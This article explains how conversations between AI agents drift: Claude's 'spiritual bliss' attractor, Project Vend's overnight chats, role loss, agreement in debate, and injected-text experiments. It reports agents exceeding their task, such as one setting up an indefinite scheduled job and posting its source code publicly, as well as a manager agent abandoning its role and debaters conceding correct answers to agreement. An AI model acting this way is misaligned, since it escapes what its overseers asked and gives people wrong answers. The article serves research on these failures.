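# Deliberately adding variety to conversations between AI agents to prevent drift

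## How conversations between AI agents drift

Drift is a lasting, unintended movement away from the task, topic, roles or range of ideas of a conversation between AI agents. An AI agent is a language model, such as Claude or GPT, that works through several steps toward a goal, often with tools such as a web browser or a company chat channel. Developers now often connect agents so that one plans and another carries out the plan, or so that several review each other's work. Much of what an agent reads then comes from other agents, so small habits in the models' writing can reinforce themselves. One group of remedies deliberately adds variety by introducing a different model, some randomness, a dissenter, a person, or a fact from outside the conversation.

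### The loop

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes the probability of every possible next token and then picks one, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the pick is. The probabilities depend on the context, which is all the text the model can see when it writes, and the context has a limited size. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, it gave Claude tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not have fit in the context.

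When two agents talk, agent A writes a message and software copies it into agent B's context, usually in the slot where a person's message would go. A's wording then influences the probability of every token in B's reply. The software copies that reply into A's context, and the cycle repeats. A personal blog post, *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, describes a basic version in about 300 lines of code, which links two Claude instances with the same standing instructions and starts them off with "Hello there." The exchanges converged on a few patterns that were hard to break out of. This was one hobbyist's test, but it shows that the effect can occur in a very simple setup.

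A habit that is invisible in a single reply can dominate a long exchange. Suppose, in a simplified model, that each message carries over 95% of the effusiveness of the message before it and adds one unit of its own. The first message has one unit, which a reader would hardly notice, but over many turns the level climbs toward 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 units. If outside material reduced the carry-over to 50%, the level would settle at 2. Real conversations are not this linear.

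A self-reinforcing loop is an exchange in which each output makes similar later outputs more likely. An attractor is a pattern that conversations settle into from different starting points and return to after small disturbances. Both seem most likely when the agents start with the same habits. In self-play, a conversation between copies of one model, the agents share all their habits. Models from one family, which come from the same developer and share training data and methods, probably share many.

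### Four kinds of drift

*Verbatim repetition* is the easiest kind of drift to spot. For example, two agents keep answering each other's goodbyes, and their messages shrink until both are sending the same emoji.

*Convergence on a theme or style* can happen even when the agents never repeat a sentence. For example, two agents might start by discussing garden design, move on to the patience of trees, and by the fortieth message be writing free verse about the unity of living things.

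*Loss of an assigned role* means that an agent stops doing the job set out in its instructions, for example when an agent told to buy starts arguing the seller's side.

Agents can drift by agreeing too early, before any of them has examined the question. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an example from the later months of an office shop run by an AI agent. An engineer proposed a contract for a large quantity of onions in January, at a price fixed in advance. The shopkeeping agent and a second agent acting as its manager both agreed. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

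A remedy for one kind of drift may do nothing for another. Random changes to the wording could break up a string of identical messages without changing the theme. A dissenting agent may delay agreement, but it doesn't particularly help a buying agent remain a buyer. A single conversation can also drift in more than one way, converging first on a theme and later on a single repeated symbol.

### Claude in conversation with itself

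The best-known case of convergence on a theme comes from the Claude 4 system card, the test results Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic's researchers connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and gave them almost no direction, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom." In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic writing. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or blank messages representing silence. Anthropic named this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

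The vocabulary was very similar across conversations. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, an average of about 96 times in each, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

*Claude Finds God* is a magazine interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, two Anthropic researchers who ran such experiments. In it, Bowman called bliss the default outcome, especially for Opus, though a prompt that steers elsewhere can prevent it. Bowman had also written prompts in the style of the dark prophecies that hobbyists had posted from their own Claude conversations, to try to provoke similar ones. Almost none appeared, and the conversations kept reaching the bliss state. So conversations with different starting points do end up in the same pattern, which is half of what "attractor" means. The other half is that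 a conversation returns to the pattern after a disturbance. Testing that requires pushing a conversation off course and watching where it goes.

When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation whenever they chose, the instances stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they rarely reached the spiritual stage. This fits Bowman's description of the usual course, in which the models discuss a subject, reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude, and then become blissful. The late stages may therefore occur partly because the set-up requires the models to keep sending messages when they have nothing left to discuss.

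Giving the model a task lowered the risk of drift but did not remove it. Anthropic also ran automated safety tests in which the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. Claude Opus 4 entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of these interactions. In one, an automated auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behavior. Claude began by planning a criminal network, with dead drops and cryptocurrency mixing, and ended with short lines about a gateless gate. The 13% figure combines very different tests, so it is a poor guide to how often this would happen in any particular workplace.

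Later Claude models talk about other things. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Every conversation started from some phrasing of "You may act freely in this open-ended context."

| Model | Most common main topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness and experience | 72% |
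| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. For Mythos Preview, the drop is smaller than it looks because part of it is only a change of label. The uncertainty it discusses is mostly about its own experience, and it typically opens by asking the other instance what its experience is like.

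The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Other endings replaced it, including coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish, which a filter for repeated text could miss entirely. Anthropic also noticed that some conversations began with the models inventing a small task to work on together, but this structure faded within a few turns. Newer training has changed how these conversations end without giving them a lasting purpose. Anthropic's cards for Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, and Claude Mythos 5.1, in September, list no section on self-conversations, so they offer no comparable figures for those models.

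### Why it happens

The most popular explanation is that the loop amplifies a small bias. Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to asking an image generator to copy a picture, then copy the copy, and so on many times. The result can be a grotesque caricature that has lost nearly everything in the original. Alexander thinks the generator alters people's appearance very slightly in the same direction each time, too little to notice in one copy. On his view, Claude has a slight lean toward spiritual talk because training it to be friendly, open-minded and curious produced a character that is "kind of a hippie." Claude still answers a question about flatworm genetics on topic, but when two copies talk with no outside subject, the lean accumulates.

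Alexander did not test this theory. It fits the figures from the Claude 4 card, where nearly every free conversation turned to the same themes but only about one in eight of the task-based ones reached bliss. But amplification alone does not explain why the conversations change in kind. Bowman and Fish described them moving from ordinary discussion of consciousness to wilder speculation, then to manic joy, and then to a calm near-silence. Fish pointed out that if philosophical talk were simply reinforcing itself, the philosophy should just get deeper. Each stage may fill the context with text that makes a different tendency the strongest one, but nobody has shown this.

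A second mechanism, self-reinforcing repetition, could account for the end of the sequence. Models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a phrase that already appears five times in the context is likely to appear again, and a sixth use makes it likelier still. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) cite 2022 work by Xu and colleagues on such loops in language models, and a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues that found circular exchanges in seven multi-agent systems. They add that newer models have overcome the problem in many cases, though it has reappeared in new forms in models that reason at length before answering. Repetition explains why a conversation gets stuck better than it explains what the conversation gets stuck on. It can keep two agents exchanging spiral emoji, but something else must have led to the first one.

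Training models to be agreeable is a plausible cause of this drift. Bowman guessed that during fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's manner, models learn to make conversations warmer and more open-hearted. When that tendency builds on itself 50 times, Bowman said, "you get mantras and spiral emojis." The evidence is indirect. Bowman conceded that comparing Claude models cannot isolate a cause, because they differ in their training data and in several stages of training at once.

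*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on drift toward agreement. The researchers gave two copies of a model opposing personas and a choice between two options with no correct answer, such as whether a manager should put an assigned goal ahead of avoiding harm to others. The copies argued for ten rounds, and each saw everything both had written except the final choices, which the researchers removed. The models came from the Ministral, Qwen and Gemma families. Pairs that began in disagreement moved toward agreement over the rounds. The models always output the most probable next token, so the shift did not come from random sampling.

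A very simple formula describes the average course. Let *b* be the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees at the next turn, and *a* the chance that an agreeing pair splits. Starting from disagreement, the probability of agreement after *t* turns is

p(t) = b/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^t].

With made-up values of 0.2 for *b* and 0.05 for *a*, three quarters of the pairs agree after ten turns, and the share levels off at 80%. Across the models and datasets, the formula's predictions differed from the observed agreement rate by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a guess that didn't use the turn number.

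Every conversation in the analysis began in disagreement, so agreement could only rise, and the informative results are how fast it rose and where it stopped. The rise does not prove that agreement reinforces itself, because the formula uses fixed chances of switching. Agreement can accumulate simply because pairs reach it at a steady rate and seldom split again. None of these agreements were errors, since the questions had no right answers. Simhi and colleagues found one suggestive detail in the models' internal activity. After a change of mind, the written answer switched to agreement before the internal signal of agreement had fully shifted. This would be expected if models concede in words first, but the signal was too noisy to interpret in any single conversation.

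### Drift in working agents

Unlike agents in laboratory self-conversations, the agents running the Project Vend shop had customers and work to do, but their conversations still drifted. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave the shopkeeping agent, Claudius, a manager named Seymour Cash to impose discipline, and the two discussed strategy in a private chat channel. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the pair had been writing to each other all night and that their messages had spiraled into talk of "eternal transcendence." In the published excerpt, Cash announces an ultimate final achievement after 12 hours and 47 minutes, and Claudius repeats the phrase in capitals and adds a list of "ultimate completion metrics." The messages still include revenue figures, alongside claims of an infinite sales pipeline across four continents. Anthropic noted the resemblance to the bliss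 state.

Cash also drifted from its role in a less obvious way. It denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the full value of the sale. Anthropic observed that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which made sense because both ran on the same underlying model. An agent with a clearly separate job, designing and ordering merchandise, worked better. More aggressive prompting eventually stopped the nightly rambling. Anthropic suspected that training to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems, though it did not specifically link the overnight chats to that training.

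The *Agents of Chaos* experiment deliberately tried to produce loops. Shapira and colleagues ran agents with email, chat accounts and their own virtual machines for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, both running on Kimi K2.5, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens without collapsing into repetition. The agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. Because the researcher had ordered the relay, the case isn't evidence of how often agents fall into loops unprompted, but it does show that a conversation can drift from its purpose while every message in it looks productive.

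In an earlier attempt, the researcher had asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux's own messages came back to it tagged with its user ID, and it took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in public to compare with the supposed copy. After about six minutes, Flux worked out the mistake and ended the conversation. The cause was a labeling problem in the software, and nothing in the account suggests that a bias built up over many turns. Ordinary software faults like this probably explain some of what looks like drift.

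People also misread these conversations. This line of experiments began when the agents' owner saw them answering each other, panicked, and shut Flux down. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages, which kept the exchange going.

### Five remedies

Mixing model families puts models with different training into one conversation, so each is less likely to repeat another's habits. Adding random noise means raising the temperature or altering the text itself, in the hope of breaking a repetitive pattern. A scripted dissenter, or devil's advocate, is an agent instructed to oppose the emerging view whatever its own answer would be. Bringing in people at intervals adds messages that no model wrote, as when an employee mentioned the onion law. A grounding check compares the conversation with something outside it, such as a test result, a document or the original brief.

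## Measuring drift and testing whether a remedy lasts

A drifting conversation will usually change for a turn or two when someone adds a dissenter or a message from a person. That change alone is weak evidence that the remedy works, because the conversation might have changed anyway through random sampling, and it might return to its old pattern ten messages later. A fair test uses a measure that suits the kind of drift, compares treated conversations with untreated ones, and checks both again well after the intervention.

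### Choosing a measure

Word overlap is the simplest measure, and it suits verbatim repetition. Jaccard distance, for example, compares the distinct words in two messages:

distance = 1 − (number of words in both messages) / (number of words in either message)

"I like to go to the local pharmacy" and "I like to go to the local library" contain eight distinct words in total. Two of the eight are not shared, so the distance is 2/8, or 0.25. Identical messages have a distance of 0. A related score, BLEU, counts shared phrases as well as single words, so it is better at detecting a fixed formula. Neither score detects paraphrase. "Goodbye, my friend" and "Farewell, dear companion" count as completely different because they have no words in common.

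Embedding distance is meant to catch the similarity of meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. For two messages with vectors *u* and *v*, the cosine distance is

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of the vector. The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

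*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) tested these measures on open-ended conversations between two older base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, which continue text and have had no training as chat assistants. The researchers read the transcripts and judged that 35 of 50 conversations became repetitive within 25 turns. They then wrote a rule that flags a conversation when the distance between successive messages stays below a cutoff for three steps in a row, and chose the cutoff by comparing the rule's results with their own judgments. Embedding distance gave the clearest signal, dropping sharply and staying low in most of the repetitive conversations.

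Some of the other 15 conversations drifted off topic instead, and a few switched abruptly to computer code or lists of numbers. A check for repetition would miss these. It would also miss a conversation that moves gradually from garden design to the unity of living things, because each message is similar to the one before. Comparing every message with the original brief as well should catch that gradual drift. Embeddings may also be similar for messages that differ in a small but important way, such as "approve the refund" and "do not approve the refund".

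A low distance is ambiguous. Maiti and colleagues treat it as a symptom of collapse. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies the same kind of distance to one agent's successive outputs and instead treats a persistently high value as the warning sign, because it suggests that the agent keeps revising its beliefs. The paper adds that a low value can still mean that the agents are converging on a shared mistake. But two agents working steadily through a contract without any problems would also produce a low value.

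Distance measures are of little use for detecting role loss, because when a buying agent starts to argue for the seller, both agents are still talking about the same hotel room at the same price. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) therefore used a judge model, a language model that reads a transcript and grades it. They ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly negotiations between a customer agent and a seller agent, and had GPT-4o read the completed ones. For each, the judge reported whether an agent had taken on its partner's role and, if so, which agent and which message first showed it.

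People also checked 150 of these conversations, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs 91.1% of the time. The sample held equal numbers of conversations with and without role loss, so this figure is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy where role loss is rare. A judge that wrongly flagged one in twenty conversations without role loss would produce a measured rate of 5% even if the true rate were zero. The study's rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting, so the lowest rates could partly reflect judge error.

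The success rate alone would not have revealed the drift. About 93% of the conversations ended in a deal, and the judge examined only those, so the customer agents it found had begun to speak for the hotel had still booked a room, though possibly on worse terms for their clients.

Another way to measure role loss is to ask the agent about its role. In *SPASM* (2026), the software asks a fixed set of questions about the role before each turn, then measures how far the answers have moved from a baseline. It asks them in a separate call to the same model, with the same role description and the conversation so far. The answers never enter the conversation, so the questioning cannot disturb it. However, an agent may describe its role correctly and still not perform it. For example, Seymour Cash, the manager agent in Anthropic's shop, was lenient but might well have called itself strict.

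For agents answering test questions, the natural measure of drift is how often discussion turns right answers wrong. In multi-agent debate, agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise over several rounds. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents that changed their answers during debate went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

Raw counts of this kind can mislead, because a group that starts with mostly right answers has more of them to lose. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports that in ordinary debate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, 14.85% of all answers went from right to wrong and 6.11% went from wrong to right. But nearly 82% of the answers were right at the start, so debate overturned about 18% of the initially right answers and corrected about 33% of the initially wrong ones.

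*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) turns this comparison into a ratio, dividing the chance that a wrong answer is corrected by the chance that a right one is overturned. For the MMLU figures, the ratio would be about 1.8. On AIME, a hard mathematics contest, it fell below 1 for two kinds of debate, meaning that right answers were more likely to be overturned than wrong ones were to be corrected. The ratio does not replace accuracy, which fell from about 82% to 73% on the MMLU figures even though the ratio was above 1. Neither measure can be computed for an open-ended conversation, which has no right answer.

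Whether a remedy appears to work can depend on whether the test measures changes in agents' answers or in their willingness to endorse their earlier wording. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents facing forced opposition changed their chosen option in 7.7% of cases, only slightly more than the 6.4% in ordinary debates. Yet one of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, became clearly less willing to endorse its earlier wording. Its rating fell from 6.76 to 5.54 under forced opposition, compared with a fall to 6.26 after an ordinary debate.

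### Setting up the comparison

The basic comparison is between a treated run and an untreated one with the same models, instructions and opening message. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) reports a careful version of this comparison for debates on test questions. Three copies of a model answered each question and then had three rounds to revise. In one condition, they saw each other's responses. In the other, called reflection, they received the same message with those responses removed.

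Agents also change their minds during reflection, so counting only the changes in debate would exaggerate how much the agents influence each other. Batra and colleagues found that unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after reflection, depending on the model. The comparison let them attribute this increase to the discussion.

When a remedy adds a message, it also helps to test a dummy treatment, such as an irrelevant message of the same length. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether the message's content mattered or any interruption would have had the same effect.

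Testing a remedy takes more than one untreated run, because two untreated runs from the same start will often end differently through random sampling alone. The chance difference is how often this happens. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that repeating a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 could produce a different text every time, while at temperature 0 the share of distinct texts fell as low as 9%. Such differences between single replies can add up over a whole conversation.

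The effect of a remedy is then

net effect = (share of treated runs that end differently from their untreated twins) − (share of untreated pairs that end differently)

Suppose 60% of treated conversations end on a different theme from their untreated counterparts. If two untreated conversations with the same start end on different themes only 10% of the time, the remedy probably had an effect, but if they do so 55% of the time, it had very little.

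The last requirement is to measure the conversation again later. Lasting escape means that a conversation leaves its earlier pattern after an intervention and is still outside it at the end. *The Mirror Loop*, a forum post about a model critiquing its own text, gives a small example in which one grounding check at the third step still made a difference after the checks had stopped. Untreated runs also need to be measured later, because a conversation that settles down after an intervention might have settled down anyway. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in long interactions tended to level off rather than grow without limit.

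Measuring drift and testing remedies both require many conversations. The internal signal of agreement that Simhi and colleagues tracked reversed direction at more than half of the turns in a typical conversation, though its average over many conversations followed a smooth curve. The sample size is the number of separate conversations, since 50 messages from one conversation are not 50 independent observations. Batra and colleagues had the same problem with three agents answering each question, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole questions.

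### An experiment with injected text

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) reports the most complete test of this kind. In the main experiment, a single model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, continued its own text for 30 steps, adding about 600 characters each time. This is a simpler version of the loop between two agents.

Kaplanski injected text at step 15, halfway through a run, and watched where the run went. The text came from late in a different run of the same kind of loop, so that it would seem to fit. Injections ranged from 5 to 400 tokens (about 300 words). Each starting text also had runs without an injection, some to compare with the injected run and some to compare with each other.

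To decide whether two runs had ended in the same place, Kaplanski embedded the most recent 4,000 characters of each run at every step and used a standard algorithm to sort the embeddings into 12 clusters, which are groups of texts that the embedding model places close together. The largest set of runs had 200 treated runs at each dose.

| Injected tokens | Ended in a different cluster from the untreated twin | After subtracting the chance difference | Changed cluster at injection and stayed in the new one |
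|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 points | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Judging by the first column alone, a few sentences are enough to redirect half of the runs. Kaplanski's estimates of the length needed are around 40 tokens. But 34.7% of the untreated pairs also ended in different clusters, so at 400 tokens the injection accounts for only about 32 of the 67 points. Because of this chance difference, the net effect would be only 65 points even if an injection redirected every run.

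The later reading lowers the estimate further. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster right after the injection. By the final step, 32 of them were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the original one, and 24 had moved to another. Kaplanski puts lasting escape at about 36% for this dose, but adding the 32 and the 24 gives 56 escapes, or 28%. In all, 134 runs ended in a different cluster from their twins, so at least 65 of them did so without changing cluster right after the injection.

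The percentages depend on the grouping method. When Kaplanski used four clusters instead of 12, the share staying in the new cluster at 400 tokens fell from 16% to 10%. Switching to an algorithm based on dense regions raised it to 39.5%. Using only the final output instead of the last 4,000 characters gave 27%. No version reached half, so the broad conclusion holds, but a developer who chose the grouping after seeing the results could report almost any figure between 10% and 39.5%.

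The results also depended on the starting texts, which came from only five families, such as philosophical and emotional prompts. In a smaller pilot with ten runs per family at each dose, 200 tokens switched 90% of the philosophical runs but 40% of the emotional ones. When Kaplanski resampled whole families to check the precision of the 40-token estimate, the 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 242 tokens.

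In a pilot with 50 runs per condition, injecting text from another run switched 54% of the loops, compared with 24% for an off-topic encyclopedia-style paragraph and 18% for a string of random words. The last two figures are lower than the chance difference in the larger experiment, so irrelevant text seems to have had little or no effect on this loop. This is a poor sign for remedies that rely on interruption alone.

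### What the model can still see

Whether an intervention lasts should depend partly on memory, because a model can't respond to text that is no longer in its context. The runs described so far kept only the most recent 12,000 characters. Many working agents have a similar limit or replace old messages with summaries. Kaplanski repeated the experiment with the full history and also tested larger doses.

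| Injected tokens, full history | Changed cluster at injection | Outside the original cluster at the end | Still in the new cluster at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

Lasting escape passed 50% near 400 tokens and leveled off at roughly 75 to 80% by 1,500. Kaplanski concludes that in the clipped runs, the injection dropped out of the loop's memory and the loop drifted back toward its old pattern. By the same reasoning, a single message can't easily derail or correct an agent with a short memory.

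The principle is sound, but the figures fit this explanation badly. At about 600 characters a step, the 14 steps after the injection add up to about 8,400 characters, so a message injected at step 15 should still have been inside the 12,000-character limit at the end. If forgetting were the cause, similar shares of runs would also jump at the injection in both set-ups, and the results would diverge only later. But 34.5% of the clipped runs jumped at 400 tokens, compared with 68% of the full-history runs, even though clipping normally began only around step 19. Among the runs that jumped, about four in five escaped under each rule. Something other than memory probably explains part of the gap. For example, the algorithm may have drawn the clusters differently for the two batches.

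The results for very large doses should be interpreted cautiously for another reason. An injection of 1,500 tokens is about 6,000 characters, but Kaplanski embedded only 4,000. The text measured right after the injection was therefore all pasted text, which made a change of cluster almost guaranteed. This also helps explain the odd dip at 2,000 tokens in the last column. When Kaplanski recorded the new cluster three steps later, after the model had written some text of its own, the dip shrank by about half. Running the loops for another 50 steps removed most of the rest. Researchers testing a remedy should therefore take the first reading a few turns after the intervention and the last reading as late as the budget allows.

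Varied text had a more lasting effect than repeated text. When the large injections joined several different passages, 74 to 79% of runs escaped. When Kaplanski repeated one passage to the same length, only 54 to 58% did. Kaplanski suggests that a loop recovers more easily from a single repeated signal. The repeated version had only 50 runs per dose, but few experiments compare varied and uniform material directly.

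### Adding text and overwriting it

Two of Kaplanski's loops kept no transcript, only the latest version of the text. The model rewrote that text at every step, by paraphrasing it or by summarizing and negating it. These loops looked extremely fragile, since injected text switched 94 to 100% of the runs, and even random words switched every run.

This happened because the software replaced the model's output with the injected text. That output was the loop's entire memory, so the model had no earlier text to return to. Kaplanski checked this by showing the model the injected text for one step while keeping the model's own output as the next state. With this change, the switching rate at 200 tokens fell from 98% to 18% in the paraphrasing loop and from 92% to 12% in the other.

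The same check on the loop that keeps a transcript provides better evidence about memory than the clipping experiment. At 200 tokens, 70% of runs switched when the injected text stayed in the transcript. When the software removed the text after the model had processed it once, 36% switched, which is about the rate expected by chance. Each condition had only 50 runs, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the text clearly had more influence when it stayed in the transcript.

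When agents condense their conversations into summaries, a person's correction may have no lasting effect if the summary leaves it out. If the summary contains little besides the correction, the conversation will look thoroughly redirected, mainly because the software has deleted what came before. Researchers can't distinguish these cases unless they record how the system handles old messages.

### From loops to agents

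Kaplanski also ran a dialogue loop in which gpt-4o-mini played both a curious user and a helpful assistant. This is much closer to two agents talking, but the results were harder to interpret. Off-topic text of just 20 tokens switched 70% of the runs, while 400 tokens switched only 58%. Because the effect did not grow with the amount of text, it may be mostly chance difference between runs. The 35% figure can't be used to check this, because it comes from the loop in which one model continued a single text, and two untreated dialogues could easily differ more often than that.

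The study has a single author, and its two models are small and old for late 2026. Kaplanski reran the broad comparisons on gpt-4.1-nano, also from OpenAI, and again found that matching text switched more runs than random words did (38% versus 18%). The 40-token estimate, the chance difference and the escape rates come only from gpt-4o-mini. The method is more likely than the numbers to apply to other models and to real conversations.

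Movement between clusters also doesn't measure quality. A conversation stuck on a false claim counts as stable, and one that moves from a loop of spiral emoji to a loop of farewells counts as an escape. For working agents, Kaplanski suggests keeping the same comparisons but replacing the clusters with outcomes such as which files an agent changed or which software tests passed. Only outcomes like test results show whether the agents are doing their job better.

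## Mixing model families in open-ended conversation

In the experiments so far, mixing model families usually changed where an open-ended conversation ended up, but there is little evidence that it stopped the drift. If two copies of one model drift because they share the same habits, a partner from another family might not reinforce those habits. A model without Claude's lean toward spiritual talk, for example, would give Claude less of it to build on. But the partner has habits too, so the pair may settle into a blend of both, or the partner may pick up Claude's.

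### Running each model with itself first

A developer who wants to pair models A and B should first run A with A and B with B, under the same conditions as the mixed conversations. Each model should speak first in half of the mixed conversations. If the agents have different roles, each model should also play each role equally often, or an effect of the role could look like an effect of the model. With 20 topics and three repetitions, this takes 60 conversations of A with A, 60 of B with B, and 120 mixed ones, 60 with each model speaking first.

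The mixed pair should then outperform both controls. Suppose that A with A becomes repetitive in 80% of conversations, B with B in 20%, and A with B in 40%. Mixing improves on two copies of A, but two copies of B would be better still.

Results are hard to interpret without these controls. Maiti and colleagues connected two base models from different developers, and 35 of the 50 conversations still became repetitive. Mixing families therefore doesn't guarantee variety, but it may still have helped, because they did not run either model with a copy of itself for comparison. Mixing helped a lot if copies would have become repetitive in 48 of 50 conversations, but not at all if they would have done so in 35.

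The set-up also made loops likely. Each model received only its partner's latest message, which the software cut off at 50 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. Once a message consisted of one repeated phrase, the next model had nothing else to continue. One conversation began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended as a list of local shops the writer likes to go to. The two models, Llama 2 and Mistral Nemo, date from 2023 and 2024. Current assistants may get stuck less often, or in different ways, such as thanking each other endlessly.

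### Where seven models end up

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran self-play and mixed-play with seven models, mostly small and cheap ones such as Claude Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash. In each conversation, two agents discussed one of 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms or the death penalty, for 20 turns. One agent supported a position and the other opposed it, each with a few reasons for its side. They were told to write thoughtful contributions to an online forum, but did not have to reach a decision or a correct answer.

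Ko and Geiping turned each message into an embedding of 384 numbers. They then subtracted the average embedding for the topic, so that the result reflected how a model talked more than what it talked about. They used the embedding of the last message as the conversation's end point.

In self-play, the conversations started close together and gradually separated as each model moved toward its own end region. This also happened when neither agent had a side to defend, and when Ko and Geiping repeated some of the conversations with different random seeds. The transcripts give an idea of what these regions contain. GPT-4o mini's conversation about medical marijuana turned into mutual appreciation with less and less new content. Nvidia's Nemotron ended a discussion of violent video games by repeating slogans word for word. Claude Haiku, discussing New Year's resolutions, kept interrupting to point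 out that the conversation had fallen into a pattern.

The end regions overlap more than the study's main statistic suggests. That statistic divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the squared spread of one model's end points. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the formula can't produce a value below 1, because the distance between two sets of points already includes the spread of both, so two models with identical end regions would score 2.

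Ko and Geiping also report a more informative measure, the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when points are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The score was 0.066 when they grouped the end points by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. So the choice of model shaped the ending more than the topic did, but the regions were broad and overlapped.

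### Measuring who moves toward whom

Self-play gives each model a reference point on each topic. Let *s*_A and *s*_B be the points where A and B end with copies of themselves, and *m*_A and *m*_B the points where they end when paired with each other. Ko and Geiping use four measures:

- *Partnerward pull* is how far a model has moved along the straight line from its own self-play end point toward its partner's. For A, it is (*m*_A − *s*_A) · (*s*_B − *s*_A) / ‖*s*_B − *s*_A‖². A pull of 0 means no movement in that direction, and 1 means that A has moved the whole way.
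- *Off-axis movement* is how far the model has ended up to the side of that line, divided by the distance between the two self-play end points.
- *Contraction* is how much closer together the models end when paired: 1 − ‖*m*_A − *m*_B‖ / ‖*s*_A − *s*_B‖. It is negative if they end farther apart.
- *Dominance* of A over B is the pull on B minus the pull on A. It is positive when B moves more than A does.

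In an invented two-dimensional example, A ends at (0, 0) and B at (10, 0) in self-play. When paired, A ends at (3, 4) and B at (8, 2). A has moved 3 of the 10 units toward B, so its pull is 0.3, and 4 units to the side, so its off-axis movement is 0.4. B has moved 2 units toward A and 2 to the side, so its pull and off-axis movement are both 0.2. A and B are now √29, or about 5.4, units apart instead of 10, so the contraction is about 0.46. The dominance of A over B is 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1, so B had slightly more influence.

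### What happened when the models met

Across the 17 rows of Ko and Geiping's results, the average contraction was 23.6%. Mixed pairs usually ended closer together than the same models did in self-play, but most of the distance between them remained. Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5 appear twice, once in each order, so the rows cover 16 different pairs. Counting that pair once raises the average to about 24.4%. Its two entries had fairly similar contractions, 9.0% and 11.7%, and Grok moved more than Qwen in both.

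The order of averaging makes a much bigger difference. If Ko and Geiping had averaged each model's end points over all topics before comparing them, the contraction would have been 44.0%, because differences on particular topics would have cancelled out. The direction of dominance would also have changed in 7 of the 17 rows. The 23.6% figure comes from comparing the models topic by topic, which is the sounder method.

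The average conceals large differences between pairs:

| Pair | Contraction | Model that moved more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | GPT-4.1 nano |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 52.7% | Gemini Flash |
| Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku | 36.6% | Gemini Flash |
| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 4.0% | Nemotron |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1.3% | Grok 4.1 |

The two models that converged most were both from OpenAI. This fits the idea that pairing models from one family adds little variety, though it is only one pair. The next pair combined models from OpenAI and Google, so using different developers did not prevent strong convergence.

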